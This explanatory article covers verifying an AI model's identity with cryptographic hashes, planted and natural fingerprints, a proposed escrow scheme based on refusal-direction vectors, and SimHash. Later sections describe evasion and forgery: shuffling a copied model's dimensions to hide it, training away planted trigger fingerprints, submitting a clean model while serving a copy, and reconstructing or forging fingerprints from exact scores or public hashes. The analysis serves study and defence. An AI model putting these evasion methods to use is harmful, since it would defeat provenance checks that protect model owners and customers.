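# Trusted third parties and privacy-preserving verification of model identity

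## Model identity, fingerprints and the parties to a check

Verifying the identity of an AI model means establishing which model a file contains or which model an online service runs. A company may need this when it suspects a competitor of copying its model, as may a customer who wonders whether a service is using a cheaper model than the one they paid for. The evidence is usually secret, because a model may be the most valuable thing its maker owns, and some identification tests stop working once the other side knows them. A trusted third party, acceptable to both sides, can make the comparison and announce only the result. Special hardware and cryptography can reduce how much of the evidence the third party has to see.

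### Weights, interfaces and derivatives

A large language model computes probabilities for text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, for any run of tokens, gives each possible next token a probability. In the notation of Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, the probability of a whole text x is

p_θ(x) = ∏ p_θ(xⁱ | x^{<i}),

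the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. The symbol θ stands for the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Whoever holds the file of weights can run the model and modify it.

Some companies publish their weights under a licence. Others keep them private and sell access through an interface, usually called an API. The customer sends a prompt and gets text back, sometimes with token probabilities. The customer cannot see the weights or the machine, and the company running the service decides what goes into the reply.

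Models are usually modified after their makers finish them. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data, which changes its existing weights. An adapter adds a small set of new weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer digits, pruning deletes some of them, and merging combines the weights of two or more models. Any of these steps produces a derivative of the original model.

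Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) defines distillation as training a model to mimic the output of a larger, more capable one. OpenAI accused the Chinese company Moonshot of doing this on a wide scale, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). If the imitating model starts from fresh weights, it contains no copied weights to detect. Researchers differ on whether a fingerprint should detect distillation. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) requires a fingerprint to expose both unauthorised modification and unauthorised distillation, which is much harder than exposing modification alone.

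### A suspected copy

Suppose a developer trains a language model and keeps its weights private, except for a copy given to one business partner for early testing. Some months later, a rival opens a paid service whose answers use the same turns of phrase as the developer's model and repeat some of its odder mistakes. The developer suspects that the rival obtained the weights through the partner, fine-tuned them and is now selling the result. The rival says it trained its own model from scratch.

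Neither company will show the other its weights. The developer would be handing over the same weights it believes the rival stole. If the rival is telling the truth, it would be giving its main asset to a competitor because of an accusation.

Xu and colleagues describe one such leak from January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, who heads the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model and that an employee of an early-access partner had leaked it. Models can also be copied from public weights. The team behind Llama3-V derived it from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, released it in 2024 without crediting the original, and withdrew it after other developers noticed.

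### Three questions about identity

People use "model identity" for three different questions. The file question is whether a file is exactly a given model, down to the last digit. The descent question is whether one model is derived from another. The service question is whether an online service is running the model it names. This last question matters to customers who fear substitution, the undisclosed use of a different model from the one listed. Auditors have developed separate tests for it.

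An ordinary cryptographic hash function can show whether two files are identical. It turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, returns 256 bits, written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. Two people who each hold a copy of a model can therefore check whether their copies match by comparing 64 characters over the telephone.

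A hash comparison can't show whether one model descends from another. If a toy model's file holds a single weight, the digit 1, its SHA-256 hash begins 6b86b273. If the weight changes to 2, the hash begins d4735e3a. Designers of hash functions make the two hashes look unrelated on purpose, because a hash that changed only a little would leak information about the file. In a real model, altering one weight among hundreds of billions gives a completely different hash, and so does saving the same numbers in a different file format. A copyist could therefore evade a hash comparison in a second, without any fine-tuning.

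A hash is also of little help with the service question, because the customer never receives the file and a dishonest provider can quote the hash of any file.

Descent calls for a measure of closeness. A common one is cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers a and b as arrows and measures the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the weights (0.50, −1.20, 0.80) and a copy in which the first weight has changed to 0.51, it is about 0.99998, but the hashes of the two lists would be unrelated.

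The developer in the running case wants to know whether a rival's model descends from its own, but it can reach that model only through a service. It therefore has to show both that one of the rival's models derives from the developer's and that this is the model answering paying customers. "Binding" refers to evidence for the second point, which a check can leave unsettled even when it establishes the first.

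### Natural and planted fingerprints

A fingerprint is a measurable trait by which a model and its derivatives can be recognised. A natural fingerprint arises from training itself. Each training run starts from random numbers and proceeds differently through its own data, so two models of the same design end up with different weights and behaviour. Xu and colleagues call such traits "intrinsic" and group the methods by what they examine: the weights, the activity inside the network as it processes text, answers to a fixed set of questions, or reactions to inputs optimised to provoke a peculiar response. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the direction in which a model's internal activity shifts when it meets a request it should refuse. The owner doesn't need to prepare a natural fingerprint before the model is released or leaked. But the trait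 isn't private to the owner, and Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, object that anyone with sufficient access can extract the same features and pose as the owner.

To plant a fingerprint, the owner modifies the model so that it carries a chosen signal, which the owner can later extract from a suspected copy. The signal may be a coded pattern in the weights or a trained reaction to a secret trigger. Xiong and colleagues describe an early scheme in which the meaningless string "cf" makes a model that classifies opinions answer "Positive"; later schemes plant whole questions with unlikely answers. Here the owner does hold a secret that outsiders lack. But the owner must plant the fingerprint before the model is copied and without making the model worse at its job, and a copyist who learns the trigger can train the reaction away.

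Researchers use the word "fingerprint" differently. *FLIPS* (2026) and *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reserve it for natural traits and call planted ones watermarks. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprint" for both, which is more convenient when discussing third parties, because a third party may have to hold either kind. They distinguish both from text watermarks, which mark a model's output so that people can trace the text.

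A fingerprint should survive fine-tuning, pruning and merging, but it should also be absent from unrelated models. These requirements conflict because an examiner who lowers the threshold for a match to catch a heavily altered copy also raises the risk of falsely claiming that an independently trained model is a copy.

### Two disputes of 2026

A public dispute over model identity began in South Korea on 1 January this year, when Seok-Hyeon Ko, who runs an AI startup, alleged that Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean company Upstage, derived from GLM-4.5-Air, by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a national project that required models trained from scratch, as The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* explains. Ko's evidence was a natural fingerprint. The two models' layer-normalisation weights, which rescale signals inside the network,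 had a cosine similarity of 96.8%, according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because such weights commonly start training at 1 and stay positive. Two unrelated lists of numbers scattered around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.18 would score the same. Upstage held a public session in Seoul the next day and disclosed its training records. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, reported that the dispute ended within the week with a public apology and technical verification.

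The other dispute concerned a paid service. On 2 September the Spanish company Multiverse Computing launched Quasar 438B. Its announcement, *Introducing Quasar 438B*, did not name a base model. The weights were unpublished, and a note under the company's post on X suggested that the model might derive from Zhipu's GLM-5.2, according to 杨 (2026), in *西班牙公司推出 Quasar 438B 模型，1M 词元上下文*. Two weeks later, Multiverse Computing's *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data* described the next version as GLM-5.2 with each layer pruned from 256 "experts" (interchangeable sub-networks) to 148, followed by retraining. Developers complained that the promotional posts included a European flag but did not mention the Chinese base model, as 紫牛新闻's *“欧洲最强”大模型遭群嘲* (2026) recounts. Their complaint was about credit, since the weights of GLM-5.2 are open to all.

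Upstage chose to open its records to clear its name, and Multiverse Computing chose to publish its recipe. The rival in the running case isn't inclined to disclose anything, so the developer has only the interface to work with, as did anyone curious about Quasar in early September.

### Two meanings of "black-box"

Researchers describe methods for this situation as "black-box", but they use the term for two quite different arrangements.

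In the more common usage, the examiner runs a query-only check, sending prompts to the service and studying the responses. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) ask how to tell, from its chat function alone, whether a third-party application uses a certain language model. The examiner needs only an ordinary customer account. The literature disagrees on whether such a check may use token probabilities. Some methods rely on them, but *FLIPS* excludes them from the strict black-box setting because an interface may not supply them.

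Xu and Sheng use "black-box verification" differently. In their proposals, somebody with access to the weights computes the fingerprint, and the public sees only a hash of it, a mathematical proof about it or a verdict. The model is therefore a black box only to the public. This is a hidden-weights check, which can happen only if the provider cooperates or somebody compels it to. Xu and Sheng regard their method as suited to regulatory audits with mandatory submission of models, or to platforms that already hold the weights, but not to finding unauthorised derivatives through public interfaces. They also describe their privacy-preserving versions as theoretical constructs.

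A developer can run a query-only check without the provider's cooperation. A hidden-weights check needs that cooperation, so it can happen only if a court orders the check, a marketplace requires it for listing, or the provider is innocent and wants to prove it.

That independence makes the developer's check less reliable. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reviews earlier measurements and reports that methods using the weights do significantly better, because outputs, unlike weights, vary from one run to the next. In Xu and Sheng's own comparison on 48 derivatives, three methods with access to the internals identified the right parent every time, while two query-only methods succeeded in 52.1% and 58.3% of cases. The comparison is a little unfair, since the query-only methods had to draw out a planted secret answer while the others had to pick the parent from a short list of families. Query-only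 checks do better when the copyist has changed little. Gubri and colleagues report detecting more than 95% of true matches after a single exchange, with a false-alarm rate under 0.2%.

Each kind of check also leaves the provider a way to cheat. Because the provider controls every answer, it can filter or rewrite replies that look like part of a test. Xiong and colleagues centre their design on this danger. Under a hidden-weights check, the provider can submit a different, legitimate model, and the examiner will correctly report that the submitted file is clean.

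### The parties and their secrets

Four roles recur in these arrangements. The owner, who is the developer in the running case, trained the original model. The provider, here the rival, runs the model being checked. The third party is separate from both and may hold secrets, perform the comparison or announce the outcome. The relying party acts on the outcome, and may be a judge in the lawsuit, a regulator, or a customer deciding whether to renew a contract.

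Published designs divide the third party's work differently. Xiong and colleagues split it between a registration authority, which issues keys and holds the test material, and a judge, who queries the suspect service. Shao and colleagues give registration and comparison to a single verifier, and note that there are not yet mature legal provisions for such a body. In both designs, the judge or verifier can access the suspect model only through its interface, and both designs assume that the third party is honest.

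What the parties want to protect differs too, and so does the damage if it gets out.

| Secret | Who wants it kept | What a leak allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Owner and provider, each for its own model | Anyone can run, modify or resell the model |
| Fingerprint | Owner | A copyist can retrain the copy until the trait fades |
| Test questions | Owner and third party | The provider can block them or train the copy to answer differently |
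| Customers' prompts | Customers, and the provider on their behalf | Outsiders read personal and business information |

Xiong and colleagues argue that the accused company's weights need protection, since if an allegation were enough to open a competitor's weights, companies would make allegations in order to steal them. Test questions stay useful for less time than the other secrets. An owner who reveals a prompt and its expected answer in one lawsuit must assume that the next defendant has heard of it and trained the copy not to give that answer. Customers' prompts also need protection, because an examiner who checks which model handles real traffic may see them.

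### Commitments

Secrecy creates a problem of its own. If the developer keeps its test questions hidden until the day of the hearing, the rival can object that the developer made them up the night before to fit the rival's model. A commitment deals with this. The developer takes the file of questions m, draws a long random number r, and publishes

c = SHA-256(r ‖ m),

where ‖ means that r and m stand one after the other in a single file. The string c discloses nothing useful about the questions. Later the developer gives r and m to the court or the third party, who recomputes the hash and compares it with c. Since nobody can find a second pair that yields the same string, the developer cannot have changed the questions in between.

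Without the random number, if the secret were one of a thousand plausible questions, anyone could hash all thousand and see which matched. Putting 256 random bits in front of the secret makes that search infeasible.

Either side can commit to its weights in the same way, using the weights file in place of m. Because the commitment is built on a hash, it matches only that exact file and not a fine-tuned copy. If the rival commits to its weights on the first day of the dispute, it cannot swap them during the examination, but it may have committed to a legitimate model that no customer has ever used.

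## Depositing a fingerprint with a third party

Neither the developer nor the rival will hand its weights to the other. In February 2026, Xu and Sheng proposed a way around this called "trusted third-party escrow". Model owners would keep their models and deposit private fingerprints of them with an escrow agent, a neutral body that holds something valuable for parties who don't trust each other. When a dispute arises, the agent would compare the fingerprints in a secure environment and issue a verdict that both sides must accept.

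The proposal takes up three sentences of their paper. Most of the rest is about the fingerprint itself, which they tested on dozens of real models, so there is far more evidence about the fingerprint than about depositing it with a third party.

### From prompts to a vector

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. The fingerprint records how the activations differ between requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer.

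The refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who studied 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged a model's activations for 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average for 128 harmless ones, which gave a vector. They computed one such vector for each layer and for several token positions, then kept the one that performed best on a validation set. They wanted to understand how refusal works and did not propose using the direction to identify models.

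Xu and Sheng keep the subtraction but combine many layers instead of choosing one. Let H be the set of harmful prompts, S the set of harmless prompts, and z_ℓ(p) the activations at layer ℓ for the last token of prompt p. The averages for each layer are

μ_ℓ^(h) = (1/|H|) Σ_{h∈H} z_ℓ(h) and μ_ℓ^(s) = (1/|S|) Σ_{s∈S} z_ℓ(s).

The refusal vector of the layer is their difference, scaled to length 1:

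r_ℓ = (μ_ℓ^(h) − μ_ℓ^(s)) / ‖μ_ℓ^(h) − μ_ℓ^(s)‖.

Without the scaling, layers with large activations would drown out the others. The fingerprint f̂ is the average of these vectors over a set 𝓛 of middle layers, scaled to length 1 again:

f = (1/|𝓛|) Σ_{ℓ∈𝓛} r_ℓ, f̂ = f / ‖f‖.

The set 𝓛 omits k = ⌊L(1 − α)/2⌋ layers at each end of a model with L layers, because the outermost layers reflect how the model encodes input tokens and produces output tokens. Xu and Sheng use the middle 90% of layers (α = 0.9), so for a 32-layer model, k is 1 and 30 layers remain.

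Suppose a toy model has two layers with two activations each. In the first layer, the activations average (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to unit length. In the second layer, the averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 4), which scales to (0.6, 0.8). The mean of the two scaled vectors is (0.8, 0.4), and scaling it to unit length gives the fingerprint (0.894, 0.447).

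For the Llama model, the fingerprint is a list of 4,096 numbers, which fits in about 8 kilobytes. Since every fingerprint is a unit vector, the cosine similarity of two fingerprints is their dot product, f̂_a · f̂_b.

Xu and Sheng used about 10,000 prompts from public collections, half of them harmful requests and half ordinary instructions. They found that 500 were enough, because the resulting vector had a cosine similarity above 0.98 with the one computed from the full set.

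### Deposit, measurement and verdict

In the running case, the developer would start by running the prompts through its own model and sending the resulting vector to the agent. The agent never receives the developer's weights. Xu and Sheng attach a record of the settings to every fingerprint, including the number of layers, the value of α, the number of prompts and the time of extraction. The agent needs this record later because two fingerprints are comparable only if they come from the same procedure.

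The agent does not use the deposit until the developer accuses the rival. It then needs the rival's fingerprint too, and the three-sentence proposal does not include a way to get it. No ordinary customer interface returns activations, so somebody has to run the prompts on the rival's weights. If the rival ran them in private, it could report any 4,096 numbers it liked. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and Sheng suggest that a regulator or platform operator could require temporary access to the weights behind a suspect service, compute the fingerprint and match it against a registry.

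Once the agent has both vectors, it compares them with one dot product, checks the resulting score against a cut-off, and announces whether the models are related. The proposal does not specify who would set the cut-off, or whether the parties would learn the score or only the verdict.

Keeping the deposit secret has limited value, because a rival that copied the model has the weights and can compute the same vector. Even if the developer chose its prompts in secret, the rival would come close with any reasonable selection of its own, since 500 prompts give almost the same vector as 10,000. The deposit is still useful to the developer as a reference that it can't adjust after seeing the rival's model, and the developer doesn't have to hand over its weights. Unless the agent runs the prompts itself, it has to trust the developer that the vector came from the developer's own model.

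### SimHash

Xu and Sheng hash the fingerprint with a function that gives similar strings for similar vectors, because fine-tuning shifts the vector slightly and an ordinary hash would then change completely. They present publishing these hashes as an alternative to escrow, although an escrow agent could store hashes as easily as vectors.

*Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (Charikar, 2002) introduced the method, SimHash. Everyone uses the same randomly drawn vectors, and each vector produces one bit of the hash. The bit is 1 if the vector's dot product with the fingerprint is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. With 512 vectors, the hash is 512 bits, or 64 bytes.

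Each random vector defines a plane at right angles to itself, and the bit records on which side of the plane the fingerprint lies. Picture two arrows drawn from one point on a sheet of paper, with an angle θ between them. A random line through that point separates the arrows only if it falls inside the angle, which happens with probability θ/π. The same holds for 4,096 numbers, because any two vectors lie in a common plane. The chance that two fingerprints agree on a bit is therefore

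Pr[bits agree] = 1 − θ/π,

and counting the bits that differ gives an estimate of the angle. With d differing bits out of k, Xu and Sheng compute a raw score of 1 − d/k and stretch it so that unrelated vectors, which differ in half their bits, score about 0:

S = 2((1 − d/k) − 0.5) = 1 − 2d/k.

One fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with its base. This corresponds to an angle of 43.1 degrees, and 43.1/180 is 0.2395, so about 123 of the 512 bits should differ. The raw score is then 1 − 123/512 = 0.760, and the adjusted score is 0.52. Xu and Sheng report 0.547, which is well within the variation expected from drawing the planes at random.

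Xu and Sheng describe the adjustment as aligning the score with cosine similarity, but the two scales agree only at 0, 1 and −1. A cosine of 0.73 becomes an adjusted score of 0.52, and a cosine of 0.2 becomes 0.13. A hash that preserves closeness also reveals some information about the vector it was computed from.

### Scores for known relatives

To test the fingerprint, Xu and Sheng took seven open base models with between 2 and 70 billion weights, including Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They collected the derivatives with the most likes on Hugging Face in September 2024. In the main experiment, they hashed the fingerprints of 76 derivatives from six base families, compared each hash with those of the six bases, and picked the base with the highest score, which was correct for all 76 derivatives.

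That test was easier than the perfect score suggests. Gemma 2B has 2,048 activations per layer, Phi-3-mini 3,072 and Qwen2.5-7B 3,584, and a derivative normally keeps the dimensions of its base, so the length of the fingerprint vector alone would identify those three families. Xu and Sheng also do not explain how they compared vectors of different lengths, for which cosine similarity is undefined.

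The individual scores are more useful to an agent who has to set a cut-off.

| Change to the model | Compared with | Cosine similarity | SimHash score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Base model | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Adapter | Base model | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.64 to 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning | Base model | 0.68 to 0.93 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Merging | Base model | 0.67 to 0.79 | 0.50 to 0.61 |
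| Removal of safety training | Original model | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.29 |
| Distillation | Other derivatives of the same base | 0.33 to 0.63 | 0.14 to 0.41 |
| Pruning | Other derivatives of the same base | 0.29 to 0.34 | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Independent training | Other independent models | −0.02 to 0.03 | −0.17 to 0.13 |

Xu and Sheng propose a cosine cut-off of 0.2 because, they say, standard derivatives exceed 0.80 while unrelated models stay below 0.1. The claim about derivatives is wrong by their own figures, since none of the merges reaches 0.80 and some fine-tuned models fall well short of it. The cut-off still works, because even the pruned model's cosines are well above 0.2.

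It also makes a chance match between unrelated models very unlikely. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of roughly 0.016 in magnitude (1/√4,096). The typical cosine for the paper's 28 pairs of independently trained models is about 0.015, close to what random directions would give. A score of 0.2 would be about thirteen times as large.

The "distillation" row shows a case of heavy fine-tuning. The model tested was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Llama's weights on output from its own R1 model. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) documents that models of this series inherit published base models. Xu and Sheng explain the low scores by saying that distillation transfers knowledge without preserving the original weights, but that explanation doesn't fit a model that started from those weights. A student model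 that starts from fresh weights would probably score like any unrelated model.

Xu and Sheng report comparisons of the pruned and distilled models only with other derivatives, whereas a real dispute would usually compare a suspect with the original. The closest substitute for the original is the 4-bit quantized version, which is almost identical to it. The pruned model scored 0.295 against that version, and the distilled model scored 0.568. The two models without safety training both descend from Llama 3, but the only Llama bases that Xu and Sheng list are version 3.1. If they compared the models with one of those, part of the drop to 0.5 comes from the difference between versions.

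The hash scores leave much less room for a cut-off between related and unrelated models. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to a hash score of 0.13, and the pruned model's hash scores fall on both sides of that value. If the agent applied 0.2 directly to the hashes, it would judge the pruned model unrelated in every comparison. A cut-off low enough to catch all of the pruned model's scores would also flag unrelated pairs, one of which scored 0.125.

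The length of the hash may be part of the trouble. Xu and Sheng specify 512 bits, which would make scores move in steps of 1/256. But all their printed hash scores for single pairs of derivatives or independent models are multiples of 1/64, as a 128-bit hash would produce. With 128 bits, the random choice of planes would give two unrelated models a score above 0.2 slightly more than 1% of the time. An agent who compared an innocent company's model with a hundred unrelated deposits would then find at least one false match about three times in four. With 512 bits, the chance of a false match in a single comparison would be around three in a million. An agent who holds the full vectors instead of hashes avoids the problem.

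Xu and Sheng's comparison, in which two methods of planting fingerprints succeeded only about half the time, doesn't settle what an owner should deposit. Jiashu Xu, Fei Wang and colleagues (2024) planted secret questions and answers in 11 models, and report in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that the fingerprints survived fine-tuning every time. Russinovich and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model!*, also report that the other method's performance held up after fine-tuning. A derivative can contain a planted fingerprint only if somebody planted it in the base model beforehand. Xu and Sheng say they downloaded their derivatives from Hugging Face, but don't explain how the planted answers would have got into them. Their bibliography also credits *Instructional Fingerprinting* to the wrong people.

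### Shuffled copies and close relatives

Unrelated models score near zero because the order of a model's activations is arbitrary. Activation 17 in one model has no connection with activation 17 in another, even if both models refuse the same requests for the same reasons. A copy keeps the original's order, so the fingerprint matches it.

A copyist can change that order. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *HuRef* that anyone holding the weights can shuffle a model's internal dimensions and adjust the remaining weights to match, without changing how the model performs. They were concerned with fingerprints made directly from weights, but the same shuffle would reorder the numbers in the refusal vector. Its cosine similarity with the original would fall to about the level of an unrelated model. Xu and Sheng acknowledge that they have not tested deliberate attacks, such as training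 that rotates or shrinks the refusal direction. Shuffling takes less work than either because it requires no training. An agent with both sets of weights could look for the original order, but the escrow agent has only the developer's short vector to work from.

Other fingerprints don't have this weakness. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, give two models the same m prompts and collect the activations in tables X and Y, with one row per prompt. From these they compute K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ. Each entry of K_X measures how alike the first model's activations are for two of the prompts. The similarity of the models is

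CKA(X, Y) = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / √( tr(K_X H K_X H) · tr(K_Y H K_Y H) ),

where H is a matrix that subtracts averages and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The formula compares how each model groups the prompts. Shuffling the columns of X leaves K_X unchanged, so it leaves the score unchanged too, and the two models may have different numbers of activations.

With 200 prompts and Llama 2 as the original, Zhang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.96 for derivatives and 0.24 for unrelated models. They report that the method withstood pruning of up to 90% of the weights. The method would also suit an escrow, because the formula uses only K_Y from the owner's side. The owner could deposit that 200-by-200 table of numbers and keep everything else. The cut-off would have to be well above 0.2, since unrelated models average 0.24.

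If the developer and its rival had independently fine-tuned the same open model, their models would match even though neither company had copied the other. A better formula would not fix this. In Xu and Sheng's data, a medical fine-tune of Llama 3.1 and a merged model from the same base have a cosine similarity of 0.775, higher than the fine-tune's similarity to the base itself. With a cut-off of 0.2, the agent would report a match between such models.

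Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, tested how well several methods identify a model's exact parent when the candidates include the parent's relatives. They used 22 models with documented parents and 19 candidates. REEF scored the true parent above unrelated models in about 97% of comparisons, but it ranked the exact parent first for only 15 of the 22 models. Their own method, which measures how small changes to multiple-choice questions shift a model's answer probabilities, identified the exact parent of all 22. They caution that such a score alone does not prove lineage or legal ownership.

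Wu and colleagues had similar trouble with a fingerprint made from each model's most probable next words. For five distilled models, the true base was always among the top two candidates but came first only once. Neither group tested the refusal fingerprint, so its ability to tell a parent from a sibling is unknown. Xu and Sheng's main experiment included only one candidate per family, so it could not have measured this ability.

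The score is also the same in both directions, since f̂_a · f̂_b equals f̂_b · f̂_a. If the agent finds a match, the rival can answer that the developer copied from the rival. The fingerprints don't show which model existed first, so the agent needs other evidence to establish that.

### The file examined and the model in service

Suppose that a court orders the rival to submit its weights and that the agent uses a fingerprint no shuffle can defeat. The rival runs its copy of the developer's model on its servers, but it submits an older model that it trained from scratch. The agent runs the prompts, gets a cosine of 0.01 and reports that the models are unrelated. The calculation is correct for the submitted model, but the rival's customers are still using the copy.

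The escrow agent cannot detect the switch, because it sees only a file and two vectors, none of which depends on what the service does when a customer sends it a prompt. This is the binding problem. It makes a finding of no match weak evidence, since a dishonest provider can produce one at will. A match is still fairly convincing, because a provider has no reason to submit a copied model in place of a clean one. The problem also hurts honest providers, because if the rival is innocent, its score of 0.01 looks the same as a cheat's.

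Compelled access helps only if the inspector controls where the weights come from. Weights copied without notice from the machines that serve customers would be much stronger evidence than a file the rival hands over. Xu and Sheng do not specify how the temporary access would work. A large service may run on thousands of machines, and the provider can load a different model the day after the inspection.

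Evidence that ties the file to the service has to come from the service itself, such as an attestation from its hardware or a zero-knowledge proof with each answer. Xu and Sheng suggest that their cryptographic version of the scheme would let platforms credibly commit to the identity of the models serving users. But the proof they describe covers only the calculation of a hash from a set of weights, so it would be equally valid for weights that were never used to serve a customer.

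## What a comparison reveals, and how to compare in secret

An escrow agent that compares two fingerprints sees both of them. The developer and the rival may learn more than whether their models match, depending on what the agent announces and how often it answers. Cryptographic methods would let the two companies compare fingerprints without showing them to each other or to the agent. Researchers have built such systems for faces, irises and human fingerprints.

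### The ideal broker

Cryptographers define privacy by imagining a perfectly honest broker. The developer and the rival give the broker their fingerprints, a and b respectively. The broker announces a verdict v, which is 1 if a · b reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise, and then forgets both vectors. A real procedure is private if nobody learns more from it than they would from the broker. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (UN, 2023) explains this standard for statistical offices that handle confidential data.

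The formal version uses a simulator, a program that receives only the developer's own vector and the verdict. It has to invent a record of every message the developer would have received. The procedure is private towards the developer if

Sim(a, v) ≈ View(a, b),

where View(a, b) is the real record and ≈ means that no feasible computation can tell the two apart. If the developer could have made up the whole record by itself, the real messages taught it nothing about b except v. The rival's simulator receives b and v. A third party has no vector of its own, so its simulator receives only the verdict.

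The definition doesn't cover what people can work out from the verdict. If the cut-off is 0.2 and the verdict is a match, the rival learns that the developer's vector lies within about 78 degrees of its own, just as it would have from the ideal broker.

Xu and Sheng's escrow gives the third party complete vectors, which an employee could copy. If the third party reports scores, the opponent also learns too much. Xu and Sheng's alternative to escrow, publishing SimHashes, reveals some information to everyone.

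None of these leaks exposes the weights. The fingerprint of the 8-billion-weight Llama has 4,096 numbers, about one for every two million weights, so nobody could rebuild the model from it. Someone who copied the model can already compute the fingerprint, so only people who never had the model gain from seeing it.

An outsider could compare the leaked vector with those of public models and find out which one the developer started from. They could also forge a match by reordering the dimensions of an unrelated model, the same method that hides a copy. They would put the largest number in its fingerprint in the same position as the largest number in the developer's, then do the same with the second largest, and so on. The model would still work as before. If the numbers in both vectors follow roughly the same bell curve, the cosine similarity of the two fingerprints will be above 0.99.

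### Exact scores

Suppose the agent accepts any vector q and replies with its exact cosine similarity to the developer's deposit f̂. Both vectors have length 1, so the reply is

c = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + q_d f_d,

a linear equation in the d unknown numbers of the fingerprint. With d independent submissions, an attacker has d equations and can solve for all of them. For the toy fingerprint (0.894, 0.447), submitting (1, 0) returns 0.894 and submitting (0, 1) returns 0.447. For the Llama model the attacker needs 4,096 submissions. Rounding the replies to two decimal places barely helps, because the reconstructed vector would still have a cosine of about 0.98 with the original.

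Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) carried out this attack on face recognition in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*. They attacked an open-source system that stores each enrolled face as an encrypted list of 512 numbers and returns cosine scores. They closely reconstructed the hidden list after 512 attempts, in under eight minutes. Encryption did not prevent this because they used only the scores that the system was designed to return.

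System builders easily overlook this. In *Do Not Return Similarity*, Tan and Zhou (2019) describe a self-service machine at a Chinese border-control office that displayed the similarity score. They asked five developers of such systems about the practice, and none considered the score sensitive.

The agent could refuse bare vectors and compute each fingerprint itself from a submitted model. This would make the attack more laborious, since each upload would be a 16-gigabyte file at two bytes per weight. But an attacker could still shuffle one model in 4,096 different ways to get 4,096 different vectors.

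An attacker who only wants to pass for a relative of the developer's model needs far fewer scores. After n submissions at right angles to one another, the attacker's best guess at the fingerprint typically has a cosine similarity of √(n/d) with the real one. This similarity reaches Xu and Sheng's cut-off of 0.2 at n = 164.

### Public hashes

A published SimHash lets anyone attempt a reconstruction without querying the agent. The attacker takes the public random vectors that define the 512 planes, reverses each one whose bit in the hash is 0, and adds them up.

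Each of these vectors leans slightly towards the fingerprint. If its entries come from a standard bell curve, its average component in the fingerprint's direction is √(2/π), or about 0.80. In the other 4,095 directions its components average zero. The sum of 512 such vectors therefore extends about 409 units along the fingerprint and about √(512 × 4,095) ≈ 1,448 units at right angles to it. The expected cosine is

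409 / √(409² + 1,448²) ≈ 0.27.

*Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025), a review of ways to recover a hidden direction, calls this method the linear estimator. The figure of 0.27 assumes that the fingerprint has no special structure. If most of its length lay in a few of the 4,096 numbers, an attacker could do much better. *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (2011) shows how to recover such vectors accurately from relatively few bits.

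| What the attacker has | Typical cosine with the real fingerprint |
|---|---|
| 10 exact scores | 0.05 |
| 164 exact scores | 0.20 |
| 4,096 exact scores | 1.00 |
| 128-bit SimHash | 0.14 |
| 512-bit SimHash | 0.27 |
| 4,096 bits, from eight hashes with different planes | 0.62 |

A vector with a cosine of 0.27 is 74 degrees away from the original, so most of the fingerprint remains unknown. But that cosine is about 17 times what a random guess would typically achieve. It is also above the cut-off of 0.2, so an agent that accepted bare vectors would report that the made-up vector belongs to a relative of the developer's model. Raising the cut-off to 0.4 would stop this forgery, but the test would then miss the pruned Llama derivative, which scored only about 0.3 against its relatives.

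If the agent compares hashes instead of vectors, the forger can do even better. To match all 512 bits, the forger must satisfy 512 linear conditions with 4,096 free numbers, which is easy. The invented vector then has the same hash as the developer's, although the cosine between the two vectors is still only about 0.27. Xu and Sheng acknowledge that hashes of this kind don't inherently resist deliberate collisions, in which two different inputs have the same hash. By reordering an unrelated model to fit the invented vector, the forger could probably produce a working model with the same or nearly the same hash.

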